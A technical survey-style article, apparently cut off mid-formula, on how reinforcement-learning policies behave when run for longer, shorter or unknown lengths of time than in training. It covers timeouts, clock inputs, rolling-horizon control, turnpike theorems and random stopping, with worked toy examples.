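# Reinforcement-learning policies run for longer, shorter or unknown lengths of time than they were trained for

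## Time limits in training and in use

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and changes its behaviour to collect higher numbers. Programs that play video games, steer robots and reason at length in English have all learned this way. They nearly always train in runs of limited length. For example, a simulated robot walks for a thousand steps, then the simulator returns it to the start to walk again. People then use the trained program under a different time limit, or none at all. That change can alter which actions are best, and it can put the program in situations that never came up during training.

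### Reward, return and horizon

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, chooses an action and receives a *reward*, a single number. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. An *episode* is one run of interaction, from a starting state until something stops it. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), describes the agent's job as finding a policy that maximises some long-run measure of reward. The designer has to choose this measure, and which policy is best depends on that choice.

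The usual measure is the *return*, the sum of rewards from some step onwards. If the episode can last at most $T$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_{t:T} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which reward counts. In this formula it is finite, and nothing that happens after step $T$ matters at all. With no limit, the sum runs on for ever:

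$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Now $\gamma$ has to be below 1, or the total could be infinite. (With a finite horizon $\gamma = 1$ works fine, though Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, note that people usually keep it lower anyway, to favour early reward.)

Discounting acts as a soft horizon. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$ suits an agent that runs for roughly $T$ steps. At ten steps a second, a discount factor of 0.95 therefore corresponds to 20 steps, or about two seconds. One can also read $\gamma$ as the probability of surviving another step. The expected number of remaining steps is then the same however long the agent has already run, whereas with a finite horizon the number of remaining steps falls as the agent runs.

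The *value function* gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows a given policy from there on. Many learning algorithms estimate it and use the estimate to judge actions whose rewards come later.

### Why training episodes stop

Some time limits are part of the task. A match ends at the final whistle, and a system with a hard deadline gets no credit for what it does afterwards. The finite-horizon return is the right objective for such tasks.

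Other time limits only make training practical. An agent that has learned very little may wander into a corner and stay there, so experimenters set a cutoff. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this cutoff as teleporting the agent back to the start without counting as an ending of the task. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) adds that resets make learning easier by keeping the agent within a smaller set of states. Pardo and colleagues emphasize instead that many short runs from different starting points show the agent a wider variety of situations than one long run would. Resets can therefore narrow or widen the range of states the agent sees, presumably depending on how varied the starting points are. Either way, situations that arise only late in a long run will be rare in training.

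Time limits also save memory and computation. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model's use of both rises steeply with the length of its response. Many limits are defaults, so a policy may be shaped by a limit that nobody chose with its eventual use in mind. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) gives 1,000 steps as the default for simulated walkers in two widely used physics simulators. Gymnasium, a standard open-source library of practice environments, also applies a time limit by default (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Gymnasium*).

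### Timeouts and true endings

A *timeout* occurs when an episode ends because it reached the step limit, while a true ending is caused by something that happened in the task. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, describes a pole-balancing task with both in *Cart Pole*. The episode truly ends if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart reaches the edge of the display. It times out after 500 steps, even if the pole is still upright. A policy earns 1 point per step, so one that would drop the pole at step 501 scores the same as one that could balance it indefinitely.

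What should a learning algorithm assume about the reward it would have collected after the stop? After a fall, the answer is zero. After a timeout that exists only for convenience, the run could have continued, and the last state still has a value. Many algorithms learn by *bootstrapping*, which means updating one estimate from another. After a reward $r$ and a move to a new state $s'$, they pull the estimated value of the previous state towards a target $y$:

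- at a true ending, $y = r$;
- at every other step, $y = r + \gamma\,\hat v(s')$, where $\hat v(s')$ is the current estimate of the new state's value.

Pardo and colleagues argue for using the second line at convenience timeouts too, and call this *partial-episode bootstrapping*. Without it, the agent is trained as if no reward could follow the cutoff. This mistake was easy to make because older versions of Gymnasium's predecessor sent the same "done" signal for timeouts and true endings, as the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains.

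The reverse mistake is to ignore a time limit that is part of the task. Nothing after such a limit counts, so the algorithm should treat the timeout exactly like a fall. Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car race. A driver on course to crash just past the finish line has lost nothing if the race really ends after a set number of laps, but should give up some speed to stay on the road if the finish is only where the experimenter stopped watching.

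### When the best action depends on the clock

Kaelbling and colleagues have a small example in which the length of the run decides what to do. The agent makes one choice at the start, among three routes. Each leads, after a delay, into a loop that pays the same reward at every step. The totals they print imply that the quick route pays 2 a step after two empty steps, the middle route 10 a step after five, and the slow route 11 a step after six. The undiscounted returns are then:

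| Steps in the run | Quick route | Middle route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 16 | 50 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 1,996 | 9,950 | 10,934 |

(Kaelbling and colleagues name the middle route as the best for 1,000 steps. That looks like a slip, since their own numbers favour the slow one.)

The best action in a given state can also change during a single run, depending on how much time is left. In a toy problem by Pardo and colleagues, the agent starts in a safe state where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1. After jumping, it is stuck in a state where each further step gives a reward of −1. The best plan is to stay until the last step and then jump.

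A *time-aware policy* receives the remaining time as part of its input, so it can carry out that plan. A policy without a clock cannot, so its best option in any run longer than one step is never to jump. The missing clock also disturbs learning, because timeouts look like random events whose odds appear to change with the agent's own behaviour. Pardo and colleagues point out that if an agent stays in its starting state for the whole episode, the episode appears to end there once in every $T$ steps, but if the agent always leaves immediately, the episode never appears to end there.

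If the time limit never varies, a count of elapsed steps works as well as the remaining time. If the limit changes, the count is not enough, because 900 elapsed steps leave 100 under a limit of 1,000 and 9,100 under a limit of 10,000. The remaining time can also help a policy adapt its behavior to the schedule. Jia and Chen (2025), in *Time as a Control Dimension in Robot Learning*, feed it to a robot arm's policy along with a signal that speeds up or slows down the policy's internal clock. They want a single policy that slides or throws an object into place when the schedule is tight and handles it gently when there is time.

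### Horizon mismatch and what goes wrong

The *training horizon* is the horizon that applies while the agent learns its policy, and the *deployment horizon* is the one that applies when people later run that policy. A *horizon mismatch* is any difference between the two.

The deployment horizon may be longer than the training horizon, as when a robot trained in thousand-step episodes has to walk all afternoon. It may also be shorter, as when a robot arm trained with ten seconds per object joins a production line that allows four. In other cases the horizon is unknown. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, study episodes that an outsider can interrupt at a time not known in advance, for instance when a passenger takes over from a self-driving car because the ride is uncomfortable. Some tasks have no time limit at all. Wan and colleagues list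 inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management as tasks where nobody can reset the environment. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a robot that learns to clean and tidy a house, and contrasts it with the usual benchmarks, which reset the environment whenever the agent needs it.

*End-of-episode behaviour* consists of actions that are worthwhile only because the episode is about to stop. Examples are the jump into the trap and the final dive of a simulated hopping robot, which gains a little distance but makes the robot fall. If the run continues, the agent has to deal with the consequences. A policy needs some cue to the time before it can go wrong in this way, but Pardo and colleagues mention that ordinary observations, such as the distance covered so far, often track the time well enough.

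When an agent fails past its trained time limit, the cause is instead a lack of practice. The agent may stop because every run that earned a reward had finished by then, or it may continue into states that training never covered and act badly there. Wu and colleagues describe both failures in language models that exceed their text budget.

A policy that runs for less time than it was trained for may take actions whose benefits would come only after the run has ended. Exploration is one example. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that the longer a game lasts, the more an agent should explore, so a policy suited to long games may spend a short one gathering information it never uses.

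An agent run for longer than it was trained for can also miss out on reward without any visible breakdown, which makes the loss easy to overlook. An agent that learned the quick route above from five-step runs would keep taking it in runs of 1,000 steps, and collect a reward of 1,996 when 10,934 was available.

### Kinds of evidence

For problems small enough to write down in full, mathematicians can calculate exactly how much reward an otherwise perfect agent loses by planning for the wrong horizon. Those calculations don't show how a neural network that learned imperfectly will behave. Researchers can study that with simulated robots and games, where they can run a policy past its time limit as often as they like. These tasks are artificial, though, and a hopping robot has an unusually obvious way to gain reward in its last half-second.

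Language-model experiments are closer to the systems that people use. Their limit is either a *token budget*, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) the model may generate in one episode, or a *turn budget*, the maximum number of actions a language-model agent may take. They usually test for *extrapolation*, which means that performance improves when the model gets more tokens or steps than training allowed. Failures are harder to interpret in these experiments because language models learn a great deal before reinforcement learning begins, and because very long texts can themselves cause failures.

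The most direct evidence on prevention comes from experiments that change the training limit. Researchers train one policy with a fixed limit and another with a *randomised time limit*, drawn afresh from a probability distribution, and compare the two. If they keep everything else the same, they can attribute the difference to the limit. Observations of deployed systems don't allow this comparison. The behaviour does occur in those systems and harms their users, but outsiders rarely know the training horizon, and a coding agent that stops halfway through a job may just have hit a spending cap.

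## What theory says about a policy run under the wrong known horizon

In Pardo and colleagues' Last Moment problem, a jump earns a reward of 1 and each later step in the trap earns −1. This toy problem is small enough to solve on paper. An agent that learns the optimal policy in episodes of $T$ steps jumps on step $T$, for a return of 1. If it then runs for $T'$ steps instead, its return depends on what kind of clock it has.

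### The Last Moment problem with different clocks

A policy that counts elapsed steps jumps on step $T$, whenever the run really ends. If $T'$ is at least $T$, the agent spends the remaining $T'-T$ steps in the trap, so its return is

$$1 - (T' - T)$$

With $T = 10$, one extra step reduces the return to 0. Each further step lowers it by another 1, without limit, so a run of 15 steps gives −4. In a run of 7 steps, the policy is still waiting when the run stops. Its return is 0 when 1 was attainable, and an observer could not distinguish it from a policy that never learned to jump.

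The agent has learned something true, namely to jump when one step remains. A policy that reads the true number of remaining steps and follows that rule earns 1 in a run of any length. An elapsed-step counter turns the same lesson into "jump on step 10", which is right for exactly one run length. (A countdown that somebody starts at 10 out of habit is no better. It is an elapsed-step counter running backwards.)

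The clock might also show the same number at every step:

| What the policy reads | 7-step run | 10-step run | 15-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps elapsed | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| True steps remaining | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "10 remaining" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "1 remaining" | −5 | −8 | −13 |

With the clock stuck at 10, the policy never jumps. It gives up a reward of 1 but avoids every loss, which is a good choice if the length of the run is unknown. With the clock stuck at 1, it jumps immediately and takes losses for the rest of the run.

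### When the clock leaves its trained range

The table assumes that the policy follows an exact rule. A neural network is only fitted to the clock values that occurred in training, and training does not constrain its output at other values.

Pardo and colleagues feed their networks the remaining time as a single number, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If 1,000 steps remaining becomes 1 and none remaining becomes −1, a run of 2,000 steps starts with an input of 3. Networks built from piecewise-linear units tend to extend the trend they fitted near the edge of the range, while those built from saturating units tend to flatten out. Either behavior might be harmless, but a high training score is no evidence either way, because the score never depended on inputs above 1.

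An engineer could rescale the clock so that the new limit maps to 1. This keeps the input in range but changes its meaning. In the Last Moment problem with $T = 10$, the last step has an input of −0.8. In a rescaled run of 100 steps, the input reaches −0.8 with ten steps to go, so a network that learned to jump at −0.8 jumps too early and finishes with 1 − 9 = −8. In a rescaled run of 5 steps, the last step has an input of −0.6, which meant two steps remaining in training, so the policy never jumps.

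When a run is shorter than the training episodes, the policy has seen every value of the true remaining time, but it may not have seen that value in the same state. For example, a simulated walker trained in episodes of a thousand time steps had always been walking for a while by the time 200 were left, so it has never been at the starting line with 200 time steps left.

Another option is to hold the clock at $T$ until the true remaining time falls to $T$, then let it count down. This *clamped* clock keeps the input in range and works perfectly in the Last Moment problem. Whether it works in other problems depends on how the best plan for a long run relates to the best plan for a short one.

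### The frozen clock

Control engineers deliberately keep the planning horizon fixed in *rolling-horizon control*, also called receding-horizon or model predictive control. The controller finds the best plan for the next $T$ steps, takes only the first action, observes the resulting state, and plans again for another $T$ steps. Chang (2022) explains in *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that this amounts to using the first rule of the $T$-step plan for ever. A time-aware policy that has learned perfectly does the same if its clock input is stuck at $T$ steps remaining.

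The attraction is mostly computational. *Illustrated review of convergence conditions of the value iteration algorithm* (Della Vecchia, Di Marco and Jean-Marie, 2011) says that finding one good first action is usually much easier than solving the whole problem, and that practitioners rely on the intuition that a "large enough" $T$ will come close to the optimum.

The intuition is correct with discounting, and a short derivation shows how large is large enough. Suppose every reward lies between $-R$ and $R$. Let $v_k(s)$ be the best expected return from state $s$ with $k$ steps left, and $v^*(s)$ the best with no limit on steps.

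- Ignoring everything after $k$ steps misjudges a state's value by at most the discounted reward that could still follow, so $|v^*(s) - v_k(s)| \le \gamma^k R/(1-\gamma)$.
- The frozen policy scores each action by its immediate reward plus $\gamma\, v_{T-1}$ of the next state. The correct score has $v^*$ in place of $v_{T-1}$. Each score is therefore off by at most $\gamma^T R/(1-\gamma)$.
- If the score of a bad action is that much too high and the score of the best action that much too low, the policy can pick an action that is worse by $2\gamma^T R/(1-\gamma)$.
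- The policy could make this mistake at every step. A mistake $k$ steps into the run has weight $\gamma^k$, and these weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The total loss in an unlimited run is therefore at most

$$\frac{2\,\gamma^T R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$, returns lie between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200. At $T = 1{,}000$ the bound is about 0.9, which is a strong guarantee. At $T = 300$ it is about 981, which is vacuous, and it falls below 200 only at around 460 steps. The rule of thumb that pairs a discount factor of 0.99 with a run of 100 steps is far too optimistic here, because a strong guarantee takes about ten times as many steps. *Markov Games* (Chang and Marcus, 2001) proves nearly the same bound for two-player games in which both sides use frozen clocks; with these numbers, its bound is 1% larger.

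A policy can be good even when its bound is vacuous, because the derivation allows for the worst possible mistake at every step, and most tasks don't offer that many chances to go wrong. For example, in an unlimited, discounted Last Moment problem, jumping is worth 1 − 99 = −98, so the best policy never jumps. Freezing the clock at 10 produces that same policy, so it loses nothing.

The bound also assumes that the plan assigns zero value to its final state, as if nothing after it mattered. Chang gives a more general version, in which the loss is of the order of $\gamma^T$ times the largest error in the value that the plan assigns to that state. A decent estimate of the value shrinks the loss, and a perfect one removes it, even with $T = 1$. Partial-episode bootstrapping also uses an estimate of the final state's value, but during learning.

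Another option is to let the clock run down and then restart it at $T$. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2012) bounds the loss of such cycling policies, with one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reduced to $1/(1-\gamma^m)$, where $m$ is the length of the cycle. With $T = m = 300$ and the same numbers as before, the guaranteed maximum loss falls from 981 to about 10. Restarting can still do worse than freezing the clock. In the Last Moment problem, the restarting policy jumps on step 300 and loses about 4.9 in discounted reward, while the frozen one loses nothing. Restarting keeps a policy from putting off the end of its plan forever, but in this problem finishing the plan causes the loss.

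### Failure without discounting

In other problems, all the reward comes from a final action. For example, a saver has an account worth 1. At each step the saver can leave the money alone, and it grows by 1, or spend it all and close the account. With $T$ steps left, the best plan is to wait and spend on the last step. But a saver who always acts as if $T$ steps remain, for any $T$ of 2 or more, never spends, because waiting always looks better. That saver earns 0 in a run of any length, even one of exactly $T$ steps, where following the original plan would have earned $T$.

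Discounting fixes this saver's problem. At $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting one more step turns a balance of 100 into 101 × 0.99 = 99.99, so it's better to spend, even with a frozen clock. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) makes the general point that discounting limits how far errors can add up, whatever the policy does. In a task with neither a discount nor a fixed end, such as travelling to a goal, the policy determines how long errors keep adding up.

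One might object that the saver's account grows without limit, so an unlimited run has no best plan to miss. Della Vecchia and colleagues have an example without that flaw. An agent in a waiting room can stay for a reward of 2 or leave, also for a reward of 2. Outside, it alternates for ever between a step that pays 5 and a step that pays 1, an average of 3. Obviously it should leave. But the run might stop just after a 5 or just after a 1, and the timing of the departure decides which. With $n$ steps left, the totals are:

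| Steps left | Leave now | Stay one step, then leave |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ even | $3n + 1$ | $3n - 2$ |
| $n$ odd, at least 3 | $3n - 1$ | $3n$ |

With an odd number of steps left, the best plan is to stay now and leave at the next step. (The paper swaps odd and even, but counting the rewards gives the order used here.) If the clock is frozen at 1,001 steps left, the agent always plans to leave at the next step, so it stays forever and earns 2 a step. If the clock is frozen at 1,000, the agent leaves at once. Over a million steps, the difference is a million units of reward, and making $T$ larger doesn't help as long as $T$ is odd.

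The strict alternation outside causes this problem. The paper fixes it by planning in a slightly altered model, in which every action has some fixed chance of leaving the state unchanged. This means odd and even steps are no longer strictly separated, but every fixed policy keeps the same long-run average reward. Planning with a long enough frozen horizon then finds a best policy.

The failure is milder when an investment pays off slowly. In another of their examples, an agent earns 10 a step, or can accept 1 for a single step and earn $10 + \varepsilon$ a step from then on. The sacrifice of 9 pays off only if more than $9/\varepsilon + 1$ steps remain. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is 901 steps, so an agent that always plans as if 900 steps remain never invests, and in a run of a million steps it misses out on about 9,991. At every horizon up to the threshold, one more step of planning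 adds 10 to the value of one state and 10.01 to the other, so the calculation appears to have converged long before the best action changes.

This result is consistent with the discounted bound, which covers only the loss in discounted reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, all the future gains of 0.01 have a combined discounted value of 0.99, so the best discounted policy also does not give up a reward of 9 to get them, and the frozen clock loses no discounted reward. But whoever runs the policy for a million steps may well care about the total reward.

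The same investment shows how a plan can fail when a run is too short. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, investing breaks even at 91 steps. An agent trained for 1,000 steps with an elapsed-step counter will invest at once. If the run stops after 50 steps, the agent has given up 9 in reward and got back 4.9.

### How far back the end of the run reaches

The end of the run affects only the final action of the best plan in the Last Moment problem, but in the waiting-room problem it affects the first action, no matter how long the run is. *Turnpike theorems* give conditions under which the end affects only the actions near it.

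The name comes from economics. On a long drive it pays to take side roads to the motorway, stay on it for most of the distance, and leave it near the destination, so the destination affects only the last stretch of the route. Shapiro (1968), in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*, proved that discounted problems with finitely many states and actions have this property. Each problem has a number $K^*$ such that, with more than $K^*$ steps left, every best action is also a best action for an unlimited run.

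Piunovskiy (2021) gives a short proof in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest margin, over all states, by which a best action beats an action that isn't best in the unlimited problem. As the number of remaining steps grows, the finite-run values $v_k$ approach $v^*$. Once the values for all states are within $\Delta/2$ of $v^*$, the errors are too small to rank a worse action above a best one.

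When each state has a single best action for the unlimited run, the theorem settles several questions about clocks:

- A clock frozen at any $T$ above $K^*$ gives the best policy for an unlimited run, with no loss at all.
- A clamped clock with $T$ above $K^*$ gives a best plan for every run of $T$ steps or more.
- An elapsed-step counter in a run that is too short makes mistakes only in the last $K^*$ steps, because until then the long plan and the short plan agree.
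- In a run that is too long, an elapsed-step counter starts its end-of-episode behaviour $K^*$ steps before the old limit, and the agent has to live with the results until the run stops.

With an elapsed-step counter, stopping early makes a limited number of decisions wrong, but when the policy runs past its trained horizon, the loss can grow with every extra step, as it does in the trap. This asymmetry holds only if the run that stops early still lasts longer than $K^*$, because in a shorter run every action may be wrong.

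With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1, and a margin $\Delta$ of 0.1, the proof guarantees that $K^*$ is at most 757 steps. With a margin of 0.001, the bound rises to 1,215. The actual value can be much smaller (in the Last Moment problem it is 1), but it can also become very large when two actions are nearly tied. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that, in all but some exceptional problems, the turnpike length grows without limit near certain discount factors.

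The investment that costs 9 and returns 0.1 a step shows why. An agent should invest if it has at least 240 steps left at $\gamma = 0.99$, or at least 440 at $\gamma = 0.9891$. At $\gamma = 0.989$ it should never invest. The required horizon goes to infinity at a discount factor between the last two values. People who train policies often tune the discount factor, and lowering it by as little as 0.0009 can nearly double the training horizon they need.

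In *Conditions for the Existence of Planning Horizons*, Bean and Smith (1984) ask the closely related question of how far ahead a planner must look to get today's decision right. They assume discounting, finitely many choices at each decision, and costs that eventually stay below some exponential curve. Under those conditions, some finite version of the problem has the same first decision as a best unlimited plan, but longer finite versions may not. A *planning horizon* requires every longer version to agree too. To guarantee one, they add the condition that the best unlimited plan eventually repeats in a cycle, and the result then holds for almost all interest rates. *Conditions for the existence of decision horizons for discounted problems* (1985) extends their conditions from deterministic problems to ones that involve chance.

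Similar results hold for machines and processes with continuous states. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) surveys them and uses a fishery as an example. Without fishing, the stock grows towards a density of 5, and the best steady policy keeps it at 2.75. From each of three starting densities, the best plan brings the stock to 2.75, holds it there, and then fishes at the maximum rate at the end, because fish left in the water have no value in the objective. A fleet that followed this plan by counting elapsed steps would start any extra season with a depleted stock.

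In the best-behaved problems, the distance between the optimal plan and the steady state at time $t$ is at most

$$C\left(\rho^{t} + \rho^{T-t}\right)$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\rho$ is below 1. The first term is the fading influence of the start and the second is the growing influence of the end. With $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the distance halfway through a 100-step plan is at most about 0.01. The main conditions are that the system can get close to the steady state from wherever it starts, and that operating away from that state carries a definite penalty (*strict dissipativity*, in the technical language). The final departure happens when the plan's requirements or prices at the end don't match the steady state. If the plan put the right price on the fish left in the water, the final burst of fishing would disappear.

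Without discounting, the conditions are stricter. Piunovskiy proves a turnpike theorem for problems in which, as the run gets longer, the reward added by one extra step approaches the same amount from every state. The waiting-room problem does not meet this condition because an extra step alternately adds 5 and 1. When the condition holds, an optimal plan consists of decisions that maximise the long-run average reward until the last stretch.

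*Error bounds for rolling horizon policies in discrete-time Markov control processes* (Hernandez-Lerma and Lasserre, 1990) gives conditions under which the frozen clock's loss shrinks geometrically as $T$ grows, at the same rate from every starting state. The results cover both discounted and average reward. For average reward, Della Vecchia and colleagues restate the condition as requiring that, for some $\delta$ below 1, the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs share at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of their probability. The loss per step is then at most $2R\,\delta^T/(1-\delta)$. With $\delta = 0.9$, $R = 1$ and $T = 100$, the bound is about 0.0005.

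Here $\delta$ acts as a discount factor, because if chance quickly erases the effects of each action, distant consequences can't matter much. Alden and Smith (1992), in *Rolling horizon procedures in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes*, find the same for problems whose rules change over time. But few tasks used to train agents could satisfy the condition. The Last Moment problem doesn't, since staying safe and being trapped lead to different places with certainty, and neither does any deterministic task where two actions can lead to different states. Weaker conditions also guarantee geometric convergence, but Della Vecchia and colleagues find that only the strong one readily yields a rate. Without a rate, a designer knows that a long enough $T$ exists but not how long it must be.

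Even when the end of a run affects the best first decision, ignoring it may do little damage. Piunovskiy constructs a problem in which an agent acts until its budget drops below zero. One action uses 2 units and earns a reward of 2. The other earns slightly more, say 2.2, but half the time it uses 3 units instead of 2, so it earns less per unit on average. The agent should start with the first action if its budget is even, but with the second if its budget is odd and above 1, because it then has a spare unit that would otherwise go to waste. This holds even for a budget of 1,000,001. Yet an agent that ignored the end and always took the first action would lose less than 0.6 in total reward, whatever its budget.

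## What theory says when the horizon is unknown

Often nobody knows in advance when a run will stop. A website operator can't tell how long a particular visitor will stay, but records of past visits show how long visits usually last. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. Each episode's length comes from a probability distribution, and the agent learns the length only when the episode stops. Other tasks have no such records, and the agent has to do reasonably well whenever the run ends.

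### A constant chance of stopping

Suppose that after every step the run continues with probability $c$, whatever the agent does. Step 1 always takes place, step 2 takes place with probability $c$, and step $h$ with probability $c^{h-1}$. A reward counts only if the run reaches its step, so the expected total reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_1] + c\,\mathbb{E}[R_2] + c^2\,\mathbb{E}[R_3] + \dots$$

This is the discounted return of an unlimited run, with $c$ as the discount factor. Any policy's expected total reward in a randomly stopped run therefore equals its expected discounted reward in a run that never stops. Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* and trace the result to a 1970 book by Derman.

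A policy gains nothing from a clock here, because the chance of at least $k$ more steps is $c^k$ however long the run has already lasted. An action that is best in a state on step 3 is therefore also best there on step 300. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) states that, for any constant discount factor below 1, some policy that ignores the clock is optimal.

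In the Last Moment problem of Pardo and colleagues, a jump earns 1 and costs 1 for each further step. The expected number of further steps is $c + c^2 + \dots = c/(1-c)$, so jumping is worth

$$1 - \frac{c}{1-c}$$

At $c = 0.9$ this is −8, and the agent never jumps. Runs then last 10 steps on average, the same length as the fixed runs in which the best plan was to jump at the end.

The equivalence holds only for averages. In a discounted, unlimited run, jumping always gives −8. With random stops, one jump in ten gains 1 because the run ends immediately, and about one in ten loses 21 or more. An agent that learns from sampled runs has to average out that noise.

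Random stopping also makes the agent as short-sighted as the equivalent discount factor would. At $c = 0.9$, it never makes the investment from the previous section, which loses 9 once and then returns 0.1 a step. If $c$ is below one half, the agent jumps into the trap on step 1, because the run will probably end before the penalties add up. A policy that learned to do this in very short runs does badly in a long one, even though it doesn't use a clock.

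### Other distributions bring the clock back

Now suppose that the limit is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and that the agent can count elapsed steps but can't see the limit. A jump is worth 1 minus the expected number of further steps, so it pays only if the agent expects fewer than one more step. On step $t$, the number of further steps is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $10-t$, with an average of $(10-t)/2$. The run reaches step $t$ with probability $(11-t)/10$. A plan to jump on step $t$ therefore has an expected return of

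$$\frac{11-t}{10}\left(1 - \frac{10-t}{2}\right)$$

This is −0.2 for step 7, 0 for step 8, and 0.1 for both step 9 and step 10. The agent still jumps near the end, but its expected gain from jumping is only 0.1, compared with 1 under a fixed limit.

After step 1, this run continues with probability 0.9, just like the earlier one, but the probability falls to two thirds after step 8, one half after step 9, and zero after step 10. Mandal and colleagues treat the general case the same way. They set $\gamma(h) = P(H \ge h)$, the probability that the episode length $H$ is at least $h$, and show that the expected total reward is the sum of the rewards weighted by $\gamma(h)$. At step $h$, the agent should discount the next step by $\gamma(h+1)/\gamma(h)$, which is the chance that the run continues. Unless the chance of stopping is the same at every step, this ratio changes, and the best action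 may change with it.

The ratio can also rise. Suppose a run reaches step $h$ with probability $1/h^2$. Three runs in four stop after one step, but the rest tend to last. The expected number of further steps is 0.64 on step 1, so jumping is the better choice, but it rises to 1.6 on step 2, and from then on jumping is the worse choice. The agent should therefore jump at once or not at all, which is the reverse of end-of-episode behaviour.

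This pattern arises if each run has its own constant stopping rate that the agent can't observe. Every step survived is evidence that the rate is low. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the survival probabilities for a rate that follows a gamma distribution, and one choice of its parameters gives exactly $1/h^2$. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) takes a related result from Sozou: if the rate follows an exponential distribution, the chance of surviving to time $t$ is $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ is the average rate. This is the hyperbolic discounting that psychologists use to describe human impatience. (Mandal and colleagues exclude it because the expected length of a run would be infinite.)

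The table lists the best plans for the Last Moment problem. The last column shows what happens if the agent follows each plan in a 15-step run.

| How runs stop in training | Best step to jump | Expected return | Return in a 15-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always after 10 steps | 10 | 1 | −4 |
| After 1 to 10 steps, equally likely | 9 or 10 | 0.1 | −5 or −4 |
| Continue with probability 0.9 | Never | 0 | 0 |
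| Continue with probability 0.4 | 1 | 0.33 | −13 |
| Reach step $h$ with probability $1/h^2$ | 1 | 0.36 | −13 |

A uniform limit cuts the reward for jumping by 90% but doesn't reduce the damage in a longer run. Any upper bound on run length leaves some incentive to jump. For example, if runs continue with probability 0.9 after each step but a simulator stops them all at 100 steps, the best plan is to jump on step 100. Only about three runs in 100,000 get that far, so the plan gains 0.00003 on average, and a learning algorithm would probably never find it. A bounded random limit therefore reduces end-of-episode behaviour but doesn't eliminate it, at least for an agent that can count steps. Experiments that train with random limits are needed to show how much of this behaviour a real learner picks up.

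In games between several agents, a bounded random limit may not help at all. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other in any single round, but both do better if they always cooperate than if they always betray each other. Chatterjee and Doyen (2018), in *Graph Planning with Expected Finite Horizon*, note that rational players always betray each other if the number of rounds is fixed, but may cooperate if the end is random. But even with a random end, if both players know that the game can't go beyond round 10, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 10. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in round 9, and so on back to round 1.

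Mandal and colleagues warn that replacing a random length with its average fails when a few runs are extremely long. It can also fail in milder cases, such as the uniform limit, which averages 5.5 steps. An agent that planned for exactly 5 steps would lose 0.9 on average and one that planned for 6 would lose 0.5, while one that never jumped would lose nothing. Mandal and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps a separate table of action values for each step, up to the point where later steps contribute too little to matter. With a continuation probability of 0.9 and 10,000 episodes, that is about 87 steps. The algorithm can also estimate the distribution of lengths from past episodes.

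An agent with a random time limit has to keep track of how many steps have passed. If it treats every step as the first step of a new run with a uniformly distributed limit, it always plans to jump eight or nine steps later and never does. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that some common discount functions lead agents to change their plans over time, sometimes with very poor results. It analyses a more general model in which the discount function can depend on the agent's age. When the stopping time is random, the agent should rule out at each step the lengths that the run has already passed.

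### When the policy affects the stopping time

The link to discounting holds only if the agent's behaviour doesn't affect when the run stops. Suppose a supervisor watches the Last Moment agent, and the run continues with probability 0.9 while the agent is safe but 0.4 once it is in the trap. Jumping is then worth $1 - 0.4/0.6 = 0.33$, because the supervisor's quick reaction cuts the penalties short, so the agent jumps at once. The agent still doesn't need a clock, since the stopping chance depends only on its state, but no single discount factor describes the problem.

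Many ordinary tasks are like this. A robot that has to reach a target finishes sooner if it has a better policy. Borrell and colleagues ask what this means for *policy-gradient* methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its expected return $J$. They prove that the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{N} \nabla \log \pi(A_n \mid S_n)\, Q(S_n, A_n)\right]$$

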